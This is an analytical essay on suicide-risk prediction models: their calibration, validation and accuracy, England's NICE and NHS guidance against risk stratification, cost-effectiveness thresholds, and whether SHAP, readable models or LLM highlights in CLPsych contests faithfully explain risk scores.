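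The model still ranked patients fairly well. Its c-index was 0.73, compared with 0.77 in Sweden. The c-index measures how often a model gives the higher risk to the patient who dies sooner, and 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only about 57 deaths occurred for every 100 the model predicted. Suicide was rarer among the English patients, and their records differed. The Oxford data did not include current psychiatric medication, and staff noted a mental health problem only if they thought it had contributed to the self-harm. They noted one for 15% of patients, while 44% of the Swedish patients had a recent psychiatric diagnosis.

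A clinician in Oxford could have inspected all the available inputs to a patient's score without noticing that the scores were, on average, about 75% too high. Lagerberg and colleagues found this by comparing predictions with deaths, then adjusted the formula to the English data, which brought the predictions into line with the deaths.

### What has to take the place of explanation

People who put accuracy first still want clinicians to have evidence that a score works. London wants developers to state which uses they have validated a system for, as a drug's label lists its indications, and he wants regulators to discourage other uses. He also wants tests on several varied sets of patients, prospective trials that compare the system with usual care on outcomes patients would care about, and repeated checks after launch.

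The first requirement is external validation, which means testing a model on patients from somewhere else, and many suicide models have not met it. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026) cites reviews that found studies still relied on tests within the original data. Simon and colleagues' 35% sample was also internal, since it came from the same seven health systems and years as the training data. In *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* (2020), Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues set out to validate the Network's model externally and estimate how much work its alerts would create.

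Like OxSATS, the schizophrenia model in *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide* (2026) overestimated risk in outside data, though only slightly, and its developers corrected the error. *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach* (2020) refitted its model separately at five American health systems and concluded that hospitals may do better to share the method of building a model than a finished model.

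Prospective testing means running a model on live records and comparing its predictions with what happens. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (2021), the predicted risks were inaccurate during the first five months. The researchers used data from those months to recalibrate the model, and its predictions were better over the next five.

The same study shows why developers should report results by patient group. Among patients with the highest scores, staff would have had to screen 373 White patients to find one who would attempt suicide, but 176 Black patients. The figures were 256 for men and 323 for women. High-scoring Black patients therefore had roughly twice the risk of high-scoring White patients. A single threshold may leave out Black patients whose risk is as high as that of the White patients it flags.

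Randomised trials with patient outcomes are the hardest requirement to meet. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI-based devices because they were substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without any clinical trial. Trials that measure suicide attempts also need many patients. If 5% of flagged patients attempt suicide and a good response to the flag would cut this to 4%, a conventional trial would need about 6,700 flagged patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Washington clinic had 161 newly flagged visits in three and a half months.

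### Auditing a model from outside

Testing a model against outcomes shows how often it is wrong, but not what it has learned. An auditor can find out some of this without access to the model's internal workings, by submitting invented patients, changing one fact at a time and recording how the prediction changes. Hospitals could do this even with a commercial product that returns only scores.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested in November whether an LLM could audit such models. They used records from the International Stroke Trial to train eight models, which predicted death, or death or dependency, six months after a stroke. They made three copies of each model, planted one flaw in each copy, and mixed the 24 copies with the 8 originals. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited each of the 32 three times and was not told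 which had flaws. Its only tool ran calculations and returned the audited model's predictions. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging its reports before the first run, and a program applied them.

One type of flaw subtracted 1 from a subgroup's *s*, the sum that a logistic model converts into a probability. That would lower a 4.7% risk to 1.8%. Liu and Yang also wrote a conventional audit script for comparison.

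| Planted flaw | LLM runs that found it | Flawed models the script caught |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for a subgroup | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Effect of a known risk factor reversed | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

The LLM found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. The script's perfect record is less impressive because the people who wrote it knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors.

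The LLM also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check they had set in advance. Most of those were real features of the model but too small to count, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something they could not find in the model. When a model had no planted flaw, the LLM still reported problems in 21 of 24 runs. A hospital would have to sort through such a list, although the LLM put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs where it found it.

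The test was easier than real use would be, because most of the flaws were large and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. Still, an auditor found most of the reversed risk factors without seeing inside the model. People worried about this kind of flaw in the pneumonia model. In a suicide-risk model, the equivalent would be a score that falls when the record shows a previous attempt.

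Auditing a model by querying it can't replace validation, because the audit describes the model and not the patients. It would not have revealed that OxSATS overpredicted deaths in Oxford. The LLM listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, but only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of facts.

### Whether this flag is one of the errors

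Those who want evidence shown reply that a positive predictive value of 5% describes a whole set of flags, while a therapist wants to know whether the flag on one patient is a mistake.

No display can identify which flagged patients will not attempt suicide, as the example of the 100 identical patients shows, and a 5% risk is not wrong about the 95 who do not. But a score can be wrong for a particular patient because an entry in the record is mistaken or because the patient is unlike anyone in the test data. Average accuracy does not help to find these errors, while a clinician who sees the recorded facts may catch them. This part of the reply therefore holds, but it requires the screen to show only the entries the model used, with dates, and not necessarily how the model weighed them. Babic and colleagues themselves propose something close to this. They favour something like a what-if panel,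 which would show a therapist the score without the mistaken entry.

There is also very little of the evidence that London asks for. The randomised trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center measured whether doctors assessed flagged patients, not whether fewer patients attempted suicide, and the evaluation of the US veterans' programme was not randomised. By London's standard, most suicide-risk scores therefore do not yet justify routine use, whether or not they show their reasons.

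Explanations are still no substitute for the missing trials, and if Babic and colleagues are right, a list of reasons may make an untested score look more trustworthy than it is. Cinà and colleagues deny that anyone has to choose between explanation and testing, since every tool should be thoroughly tested by default. They suggest that developers use explanations earlier, to discard clinically implausible models before anyone pays for a trial. This would be a considerable saving for suicide-risk scores, because each trial needs so many patients.

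## The view that predicting individual risk is the wrong task

Some researchers and clinicians think health services should not sort patients by predicted risk at all. They disagree with both the people who want explanations and the people who want trials, who assume that a good enough risk score would be worth having. They think care should depend on what a person needs, which clinicians can't learn from a probability, however well the software explains it. According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using risk assessments to predict suicide.

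### What England's guideline rules out

In September 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, published NG225, a guideline on self-harm. *Managing risk and safety planning within mental health services*, a letter to mental health staff, lists the guideline's four prohibitions. Clinicians should not rely on risk tools or scales to "predict future suicide or repetition of self-harm", or to decide who gets treatment or when someone goes home. Nor should they rely on "global risk stratification into low, medium or high risk", meaning an overall risk label for the patient, for either purpose. The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* explains that the assessment should focus instead on the person's needs and how to support their safety.

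The guideline covers people who have harmed themselves, so it doesn't govern a flag on an ordinary outpatient. If it did, the rule about prediction would end the flag at the Washington clinic, but the rule about treatment would change little there, because the flag only added questions and nobody lost care for not being flagged.

NHS England, which runs the health service, followed in 2025 with guidance called *Staying Safe from Suicide*. According to NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*, the guidance calls fixed low, medium and high risk categories "unacceptable" because suicidal impulses fluctuate and a person may have no plan minutes before acting. The guidance also points to a "low-risk paradox". Of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk, according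 to Healthcare Conferences UK's *NHS England Releases New Guidance*.

Ratings can be informative even when most deaths occur among patients rated low risk. If staff rate 5% of patients as high risk and these patients account for 20% of the deaths, a patient rated high risk is nearly five times as likely to die as one rated low risk. Most deaths still occur in the low-risk group because it is 19 times as large. The ratings do harm if patients rated low risk get less care as a result, because most of the patients who go on to die are in that group.

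Some supporters of the guideline overstate their case. The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) states that risk tools have a positive predictive value below 5% and are therefore wrong over 95% of the time. That would follow only if each flag predicted that the person would die and the tool flagged everyone.

But the argument about low ratings doesn't depend on this mistake, and showing the evidence would not answer it. A screen might list a job, a wife and no previous attempts as the reasons for a patient's low score. Even if all three were true and did lower his score, he would still belong to the group in which most of the deaths occur.

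### Formulation instead of a category

A formulation is a clinician's written account of why a patient is in difficulty now and what would help. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) recommend that clinician and patient work through four kinds of factor: the person's history, things that can change, upcoming events, and what protects them.

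Suppose Daniel, 44, comes to an emergency department after an overdose. He also overdosed at 19 and has had depression on and off since. Two months ago he lost his job, and he now drinks most evenings. In three weeks a court will hear his landlord's claim for unpaid rent. He is close to his sister, who lives nearby, and he trusts his family doctor.

He and the nurse agree on what led to the overdose. He took it on the night the landlord's letter came, when he had been drinking and felt he had let his family down, and he is likely to feel that way again around the hearing. They base their plan on this. He will see a debt adviser this week, his sister will look after the spare tablets at home, and his doctor will prescribe a week's supply at a time. The nurse will refer him to an alcohol service and phone him tomorrow and on the day of the hearing.

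A risk model might give Daniel a 4% chance of another attempt and give the same 4% to a woman who has just left a psychiatric ward with no follow-up, but the plans for helping them would have almost nothing in common. Even a faithful explanation of Daniel's score might list the old overdose and the depression diagnosis but would leave out the hearing, because nobody enters court dates in a health record.

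Even without the score, some of the evidence behind it could be useful to the nurse, such as a repeat prescription that Daniel forgot to mention. Spittal and colleagues suggest that researchers use machine learning to find a patient's modifiable risk factors, which are more common than suicide and so may be easier to predict. They leave open whether this would work better than asking the patient and family.

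*Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* objects that a formulation draws on the same history, strengths and current problems as the old risk tools, and that this ambiguity may be why clinicians still assess risk much as before. The nurse did predict that the day of the hearing would be dangerous, but she used the prediction to decide when to phone, not whether Daniel would get any help. That distinction is harder to keep when she has 12 patients and time to phone only four.

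The evidence for treating everyone is better than the evidence for formulation itself. Spittal and colleagues list several treatments that reduce repeat self-harm and can be offered by a hospital without ranking patients first, including cognitive behavioural therapy, brief follow-up contact and safety planning. Those findings support offering the treatments to everyone, but they don't show that writing a formulation makes the treatments work better.

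### How accurate the predictions are

NICE's four prohibitions rest on its *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022). In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel complain that the review's limitations left it with very little evidence, and that NICE drew firm conclusions anyway. Fazel has an interest in the question, because his group at Oxford develops suicide prediction tools, but the complaint is about how much evidence NICE had in 2022, and there is far more now.

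In 1983 the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny reported a study in which he predicted suicides and then checked the predictions against later deaths. Of his high-risk predictions, 96.3% were false positives, and more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, argue that all later prospective studies have found much the same, including a large one of US Army soldiers. They conclude that services should decide what adequate care is and try to give it to every patient.

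Newer models did not immediately solve the problem. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*, a study from Thailand, cites a review of models from five countries. Most had an overall classification accuracy of 0.80 or better, but their accuracy in predicting a future event was 0.01 or less. Both figures can be true because suicide is rare.

Spittal and colleagues produced the most thorough estimate of machine learning's accuracy. They searched eight databases up to April 2025 and found 53 studies of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, covering 35 million records and 249,000 events. They excluded studies that relied on patients' own reports of attempts. Of the 53 studies, 36 were cohort studies, which recorded who in a population had the outcome. The other 17 were case-control studies, which compared people who had the outcome with people who did not, often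 in equal numbers. The case-control design makes a model look more accurate than it would be in a clinic.

The pooled results include the AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a person who has the outcome than to one who does not:

| Outcome and design | Estimates | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 12 | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
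| Self-harm, cohort | 20 | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Either outcome, cohort | 7 | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 13 | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

Spittal and colleagues calculated the positive predictive values from how common each outcome was in the cohort studies, so the case-control design does not inflate them. But they used each study's longest follow-up, which makes the values as favourable as possible. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

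Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are no better than the old questionnaires and too inaccurate either to screen patients or to choose who gets intensive treatment. Of 12 accepted principles for screening programmes, they think the models meet one and partly meet another. The models rate more than half of the people who later harm themselves or die as low risk. This is partly due to the threshold. When a study reported several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the 95th percentile, and a service that flagged more people would miss fewer. The Mental Health Research Network's model caught 79% of attempts when it flagged a quarter of visits, though at a positive predictive value of 2%.

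A better guide to a model's usefulness is its positive likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity. It is the number by which a flag multiplies a person's odds of the outcome. The pooled ratios ran from 6.5 to 9.9. Spittal and colleagues worked out what a ratio of 10 would mean in different groups over a year:

| Group and outcome | Rate without a flag | Positive predictive value |
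|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 16.9% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% |

So the same model could be nearly useless in one place and impressive in another. Spittal and colleagues doubt that clinics would see the higher figures, because the most useful predictions cover the first days or weeks after discharge, when fewer people have had the outcome. About 6.5% of people harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, compared with 2.1% in the first four weeks.

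Clinicians' own assessments might add what the coded record leaves out. Bentley and several colleagues who had tested the Massachusetts prototype examined this in *Clinician suicide risk assessment for prediction of suicide attempt* (2025), using the records of patients whom clinicians had assessed for suicide risk on wards, in clinics and in emergency departments. In Spittal and colleagues' table, the study's random forest has a sensitivity of 69.7% and a specificity of 86.9% for self-harm within 180 days, in a sample of 812,114. It would have flagged about 13% of the sample, and 2.2% of those flags would have been followed by self-harm. That is more than five times the average rate of 0.4%, but still a low figure to show a clinician.

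### Predicting the coming week

Harvard's smartphone study offers evidence against this view. Most models estimate who will attempt suicide over months or years, but Nock's group tried to estimate when, using answers that patients gave several times a day. In the week before the events happened, the group predicted 75% of attempts and 87% of a broader set that also included hospital stays to prevent an attempt, Harvard FAS reported in September 2026. The paper appeared in the October issue of the *Journal of Psychopathology and Clinical Science*.

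The participants were adults who had received emergency psychiatric treatment and 12- to 19-year-olds who had been inpatients for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Each survey had 20 questions answered on a slider from 0 to 10, three about suicidal thinking and 17 about feelings such as hopelessness, anger and being trapped. Agitation was a far stronger signal of a suicide attempt than depression was. Each extra point of agitation went with an 11% increase in the likelihood of an attempt.

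The 75% is a sensitivity. Harvard FAS doesn't give the number of false alarms or the positive predictive value, which could be good or poor. Suppose 0.5% of such patients attempt suicide in a given week. At 95% specificity, about 7% of the weekly alarms would come before an attempt, and a patient who never attempts suicide would set off one or two alarms in six months. At 80% specificity, fewer than 2% of the alarms would come before an attempt, and that patient would set off about five.

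The app alerted the researchers when someone reported high suicidal intent so that they could intervene, which complicates the results. If an intervention prevented an attempt, a correct prediction would look like a false alarm. An intervention that put the patient in hospital would instead raise the 87% figure, because the same answers might have prompted both the prediction and the hospital stay. The method also needs patients who keep answering surveys. Nearly 500 of the 600 or more participants completed at least one full survey, and they answered about 77,000, or roughly 155 each out of more than 600 offered.

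The study suggests that short-term prediction may be feasible, which Pokorny's successors doubted. But it also confirms that suicidal states come and go, which is NHS England's reason for rejecting fixed categories. An alarm about a patient's agitation this week is more like the nurse's phone call to Daniel than like a "high risk" label on his record.

In the same month, Orygen, an Australian youth mental health institute, announced a model that predicts risk over a much longer period. According to Orygen's *New AI model can predict children at highest risk* (2026), the researchers assessed 187 risk factors in more than 600 children who had suicidal thoughts or behaviour at age 9 or 10, to predict who would make a first attempt during adolescence. Most of the main predictors were things a clinic can measure and try to change, such as anxiety, impulsivity and the severity of the suicidal thoughts.

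The announcement describes the model as accurate but gives no false-alarm rate either. The model probably benefits from a high base rate. Its lead developer, Josh Nguyen, says that about a third of people with suicidal thoughts go on to attempt suicide. If that rate applied to these children, even a likelihood ratio of 3 would give a positive predictive value of 60%. One could also argue that such a high rate is a reason to help all of them, since even those the model rates as low risk at age 9 have thought about suicide.

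### When a modest score is good enough

A score with a positive predictive value of 5% would be a terrible reason to detain someone, and could be a perfectly good reason to phone them. Whether a flag is worth acting on depends on what the action costs, how well it works and how much a prevented attempt is worth. Writing these as *C*, *r* and *V*, acting is worthwhile when

PPV × *r* × *V* > *C*, that is, when PPV > *C* / (*r* × *V*).

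In an invented example, a phone call and a safety plan cost $100 per person and prevent a fifth of the attempts that would otherwise happen, and the service values each prevented attempt at $50,000. Acting is then worthwhile when the positive predictive value is above 1%. If the response cost $2,000 per person and prevented the same share of attempts, the threshold would be 20%. *C* also includes any harm to the people flagged.

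Published thresholds for the cost-effectiveness of inexpensive interventions are similarly low. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes a simulation of American primary care with specificity fixed at 95%. Safety planning with follow-up calls became cost-effective at a positive predictive value of 0.8% for suicide attempts, or 0.07% for suicide deaths. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, needed 1.7% for attempts or 0.2% for deaths. Spittal and colleagues report the corresponding sensitivities as 17% for follow-up contact and 36% for the therapy. These sensitivities are consistent with the thresholds for attempts if about 0.24% of patients would attempt suicide in the period modelled.

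By this test, many existing models are accurate enough. The pooled sensitivity in Spittal and colleagues' own review is about 45% at a specificity of 95%, and the Network's model had a positive predictive value of 5.4% among mental health visits. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* also cites an economic study of OxMIS, a tool that estimates the probability of suicide in people with severe mental illness. The study found that using OxMIS in English specialist care, with extra help for anyone above a 1% risk, could save money and slightly improve health.

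However, these are simulations that depend on assumed values of *r*. A service that phones flagged patients but reaches only half of them, as the HealthPartners case manager did, has a smaller *r* than one that reaches them all, so it needs a more accurate model. Staff also tire of alerts when nearly all of them are false alarms, which lowers *r* further.

Spittal and colleagues also object that, with a sensitivity below 50%, most of the people who will attempt suicide fall below the threshold and miss out on help. This is a serious problem if the score replaces care those people would have had, but they lose nothing if the calls are added to ordinary care. Suppose a team has 500 hours for phone calls and 10,000 patients, 50 of whom will attempt suicide. If it divides the time equally, each patient gets three minutes. If it gives an hour each to 500 patients picked at random, it will reach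 two or three of the 50, compared with about 20 if it picks them with a model like the Network's.

The case for equal care is much stronger for the people NICE was writing about. About 16% of patients whom a hospital has treated for self-harm will harm themselves again within a year, and about 2% will die by suicide. These average rates are already many times higher than the thresholds in the American simulation. Costs differ between the two settings, but follow-up contact would very probably be worthwhile for all of these patients, so using a model to select some of them would mainly deny it to the rest. In primary care, the average patient is below the threshold, so a service that wants to offer extra contact has to choose which patients receive it.

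NICE's prohibitions are therefore easier to defend for self-harm patients than as a general rule against risk scores. But a hospital may not have enough staff to see even these patients promptly, and some report that nobody offered them an assessment. Spittal and colleagues worry that risk assessment distracts services from fixing these problems, and that clinicians fill in tick boxes to protect themselves from blame. A ranking could help a short-staffed team decide whom to see first, but it could also make services more willing to tolerate the shortage.

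The low thresholds don't apply to responses that can hurt people, such as the coercive treatment that some patients interviewed by Yarborough and colleagues feared. At a positive predictive value of 5.4%, a hospital that admitted every flagged patient would admit about 18 people for each one who would have attempted suicide.

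## Whether the evidence shown is the real basis of the score

A service that decides to act on a risk score still has to choose what evidence to show with it. Clinicians can use that evidence to catch errors or account for a decision only if it is accurate about the patient and is what the model based the score on.

Developers have four main ways of producing the evidence shown with a score. They can read it from the weights of a simple model, calculate how much each input contributed to a complex model's score, highlight or summarise what the patient wrote, or ask an LLM to give reasons for its own score. All four can give plausible reasons, but only the weights of a simple model are guaranteed to show how the score was actually produced.

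### Reading the weights of a simple model

A logistic regression calculates the score from a sum of weights, so the display only has to list the largest weights that apply to the patient. Each fact listed contributed exactly the amount shown to that sum, and the developer doesn't need a second program to work it out.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models like this from the start instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. Like Babic and colleagues, she points out that a separate explanation can't match a black box in every case. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the clinician can't tell which.

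Rudin adds that an explanation can match a model's predictions almost all the time and still be unfaithful, because it may reach them from different facts. Her example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both facts are correlated with race in American data, so a second program could reproduce the predictions quite well with a rule based on race. That rule would attribute a Black defendant's predicted arrest to his race, although the model never used it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, of depending on race. She would call such outputs "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. The same problem would arise in a suicide model if the explanation listed homelessness when the model had used only emergency visits, which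 homeless patients make more often.

Developers usually defend complex models as more accurate, but Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data made up of meaningful, structured facts, such as coded health records. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Reading the models revealed faults in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

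Shortreed and colleagues tested the same question on suicide attempts, using 25.8 million mental health visits by about 3.1 million people. They compared the Mental Health Research Network's existing regression with more complex models that could also use the timing and frequency of past diagnoses, prescriptions and visits. The best was an ensemble that averaged the predictions of a regression, a random forest and a neural network. For attempts within 90 days of a visit to a mental health clinic, its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.848 for the existing regression. Among visits with risk scores above the 99th percentile, the positive predictive value was 11.1% for the ensemble and 10.4% for the existing regression.

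That gap may not be negligible when counted in visits. Attempts followed 29,910 of the clinic visits that Shortreed and colleagues held back for testing. At the 99th percentile, the ensemble caught 18.2% of these and the regression caught 16.0%, so the ensemble flagged about 650 more of them, along with roughly 2,400 more visits that no attempt followed. Someone who follows London could say that a health system that chooses the regression owes the patients at those 650 visits an explanation. But the extra flags are useful only if flagging prevents attempts, and nobody has shown that it does. The comparison may also slightly overstate the regression's performance, because some of the test visits may have been used to build it. Shortreed and colleagues accept that other kinds of data, such as negative life events, might give complex models a bigger advantage.

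A readable model also lets the clinician see what it leaves out. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they have to. A therapist whose patient has just lost a parent has the same problem. If the screen shows that the model uses only diagnoses, prescriptions and visits, the therapist knows to treat the risk as higher than the score. With a black box, the therapist might count the bereavement twice or not at all.

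The Network's regression only partly meets Rudin's standard. She notes that people can handle about seven items at once, and the model has 94 predictors. Most don't apply to a given patient, but dozens might apply to someone with a long psychiatric history. A screen listing the top five would be accurate about those five but would leave out much of the sum.

An explanation can also be faithful to the model when the score is wrong. In the top 1% of clinic visits, the regression predicted an average risk of 14.9%, but attempts followed only 10.4%, so the prediction was more than 40% too high. A list of the regression's largest weights would still have accurately shown how it produced that figure.

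### Sharing out the credit for a complex model's score

Feature attribution takes an existing score and divides the credit for it among the inputs. In the invented example below, the model's baseline (its output for a typical patient) is a risk of 0.5%. The attribution program works in log-odds, the sum *s* that a logistic model converts to a probability, because contributions can be added on that scale.

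| Fact about the patient | Contribution (log-odds) | Running total | Equivalent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −5.3 | 0.5% |
| Earlier suicide attempt | +1.6 | −3.7 | 2.4% |
| Recent discharge from hospital | +1.1 | −2.6 | 6.9% |
| New medication | +0.5 | −2.1 | 10.9% |
| Regular contact with family | −0.4 | −2.5 | 7.6% |

The patient's risk score is 7.6%. A contribution of +1.6 multiplies the odds of an attempt by about five, whatever the patient's other circumstances. How much a contribution changes the probability depends on the starting probability. The new medication raises this patient's score from 6.9% to 10.9%, but on its own it would raise a typical patient's score only from 0.5% to 0.8%.

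If the model were a logistic regression, these contributions would be its weights. For a neural network or a random forest, a separate program has to calculate them. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the facts to the model one at a time, measures how much each changes the output, repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. Because the model can't run with a fact missing, the program fills each gap with values from other patients. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple model to the resulting scores, counting the copies closest to the real patient most heavily, and presents the simple model's weights as the explanation.

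SHAP's averaging can hide how a model combines factors. Suppose an earlier suicide attempt adds 1.0 to the score on its own and a recent discharge adds 0.5, but together they add 2.7, because the model has learned that the weeks after discharge are especially dangerous for people who have attempted suicide. SHAP adds the two factors in both orders and averages the results, which gives the figures in the table. The attempt adds 1.0 if it comes first and 2.2 if it comes second, so its average is 1.6. The discharge adds 0.5 or 1.7, so its average is 1.1.

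Suppose the therapist discovers that the discharge belongs to another patient's record. The therapist would naturally subtract 1.1, which gives a risk of 2.7%. Without the discharge, however, the model would give 1.5%. The attribution was calculated correctly, but it is a poor guide to correcting the score, which evidence displays are supposed to make possible. A what-if panel would give the right figure because it runs the model again.

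The contributions also depend on which patients the program uses for comparison. If a hospital set the baseline using only patients who left a ward in the past month, the baseline would be higher and a recent discharge would contribute nothing, because everyone in the comparison group had one. The score would still be 7.6%. Two clinics using the same model could therefore show different reasons for the same patient, and neither list would contain an error.

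Even a perfect attribution describes the model, which has learned correlations, not causes. If the doctor stopped the new medication and reran the model, the score would drop to 4.7%, but the patient might be in more danger. The −0.4 for family contact could mean that contact protects people, or that people see more of their families when they feel better. Asking a sister to phone every week could well help, but the −0.4 is not evidence that it would. A clinician who wants to know what would lower the risk needs a trial of the treatment.

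### Highlighting what a patient wrote

A quoted sentence avoids some of these problems. A clinician doesn't need to understand log-odds to judge whether "no one will hear from me again" is a reason for concern. But a system can quote an alarming sentence that had no effect on the score.

The largest tests of highlighting come from CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology that regularly sets research teams a common problem. *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest based on 125 people who had posted on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum. Experts had already rated each person's suicide risk from their posts. Two graduate students in clinical psychology then went through 162 posts, highlighted the phrases that supported each rating and wrote a short summary of the evidence. Fifteen teams used open-source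 LLMs, sometimes combined with other methods, to produce highlights and summaries from only one worked example.

The main measure for highlights was recall. For each phrase *e* that the students had marked, the evaluation program found the most similar of the system's highlights *h* and scored the similarity *R* with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context. It then averaged these scores over the full set of marked phrases, *E*:

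Recall = (1 / |*E*|) × Σ max *R*(*e*, *h*)

The best recall was 0.944. A highlight that only resembles a phrase earns partial credit, so this isn't the share of phrases the system found. A system could also score well by highlighting nearly everything, so the organisers calculated a second version of recall that penalises highlights longer than the students'. The winning system scored 0.489 on that version, which suggests that it highlighted about twice as much text as the students did.

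The main measure for summaries was consistency. A language model estimated the probability that each sentence of the system's summary contradicted each sentence of the students' summary. Consistency is one minus the average of these probabilities, and the best system scored 0.979. But sentences about different things don't contradict each other, so a vague summary scores well. An invented detail also barely lowers the score if nothing in the students' summary contradicts it.

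These are the results of five of the teams:

| Team | Source of its highlights | Recall | Recall with length penalty | Summary consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SophiaADS | Sentence classifiers, topped up by an LLM | 0.944 | 0.489 | 0.944 |
| UZH_CLyp | An LLM prompted as a therapist | 0.910 | 0.742 | 0.979 |
| SCALAR-NITK | Attention weights inside a neural network | 0.886 | 0.784 | 0.901 |
| INF@UoS | SHAP applied to a risk classifier | 0.850 | 0.630 | 0.934 |
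| LAMA | An LLM and lists of keywords | 0.577 | 0.513 | 0.964 |

LAMA came last for recall and still had a consistency of 0.964, so a high consistency score is little indication that a system found the right evidence. INF@UoS trained a model to classify suicide risk and used SHAP to find the phrases that had contributed to its decision. Of the five approaches, this is the closest to reporting the real basis of a score, and it came 14th out of 15 for recall. The classifier may have been weak, or the ranking may reflect how the contest was scored. It rewarded teams for choosing the phrases a clinical psychology student would choose, which can be quite different from the phrases that affect a model's decision.

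Most systems did not decide the risk level themselves. The organisers gave every team the person's risk level and asked for phrases that supported it. A system given a label of severe risk will look for statements that suggest severe risk, and it would probably have found something to quote even if the label had been wrong. The contest therefore shows that LLMs can find support for a conclusion they are given. Chim and colleagues say that neither the highlights nor the summaries explain why a person is at risk, and that an expert would have to review any such evidence.

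Systems with high average scores can still make strange mistakes. *A Dual-Prompting for Interpretable Mental Health Language Models* (Jeon, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that came fifth for recall and includes some of its errors. In one post, a person recalled an earlier suicide attempt and wrote of "wishing to do it now". The LLM took this as a wish for success and reported "self-distrust in achievements". It made this mistake when it wrote the summary directly from the post. Such errors were less common when it first extracted quotations and worked from those. In another case, it gave praise for the forum, "This subreddit is a fantastic place", as evidence of suicide risk. The researchers also tried MentaLLaMA, an LLM trained on mental health posts, which tended to describe people as "stuck" or "bothered" regardless of what they had written.

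Jeon and colleagues also changed the profession that the prompt assigned to the LLM. As a psychologist, it tended to select statements of self-dislike. As a counsellor, it selected break-ups and loneliness, and as a psychiatrist, anxiety and childhood abuse. The risk level stayed the same, but the evidence for it changed with one word of the prompt. The researchers suggest choosing the role that suits the purpose, which is reasonable advice for someone searching a long text but awkward for anyone who wants to present the quotations as the basis of a score.

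### Highlighting without a given answer

In 2025 the organisers made the problem harder. *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams had to mark signs of healthy and unhealthy states of mind in a person's successive posts and give each post a well-being score from 1 to 10. They no longer had a risk level to work back from. However, because highlighting and scoring were separate subtasks, a system could do well at both even if its highlights played no part in its scores.

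Kim's (2025) system, described in *A Baseline for Self-state Identification and Classification in Mental Health Data*, came third of 14 at highlighting, with a recall of 0.579. This is lower than 0.944 partly because the task changed, so the gap doesn't show that LLMs got worse. In Kim's tests on five people's posts, the LLM had more difficulty with healthy states. When it chose its own phrases, its recall was 0.266 for healthy states and 0.634 for unhealthy ones. People tend to write about despair in similar, explicit words, while signs of health are more subtle, such as asking for help, planning a trip to the shops or crying when there is good reason to.

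If this weakness carries over to clinics, a display built from highlights would show many reasons for a high score and few against it. Chim and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that systems' highlights were less precise and their summaries less consistent for people at lower risk. A clinician deciding whether to overrule a flag would want the evidence against it, which these systems are worst at finding.

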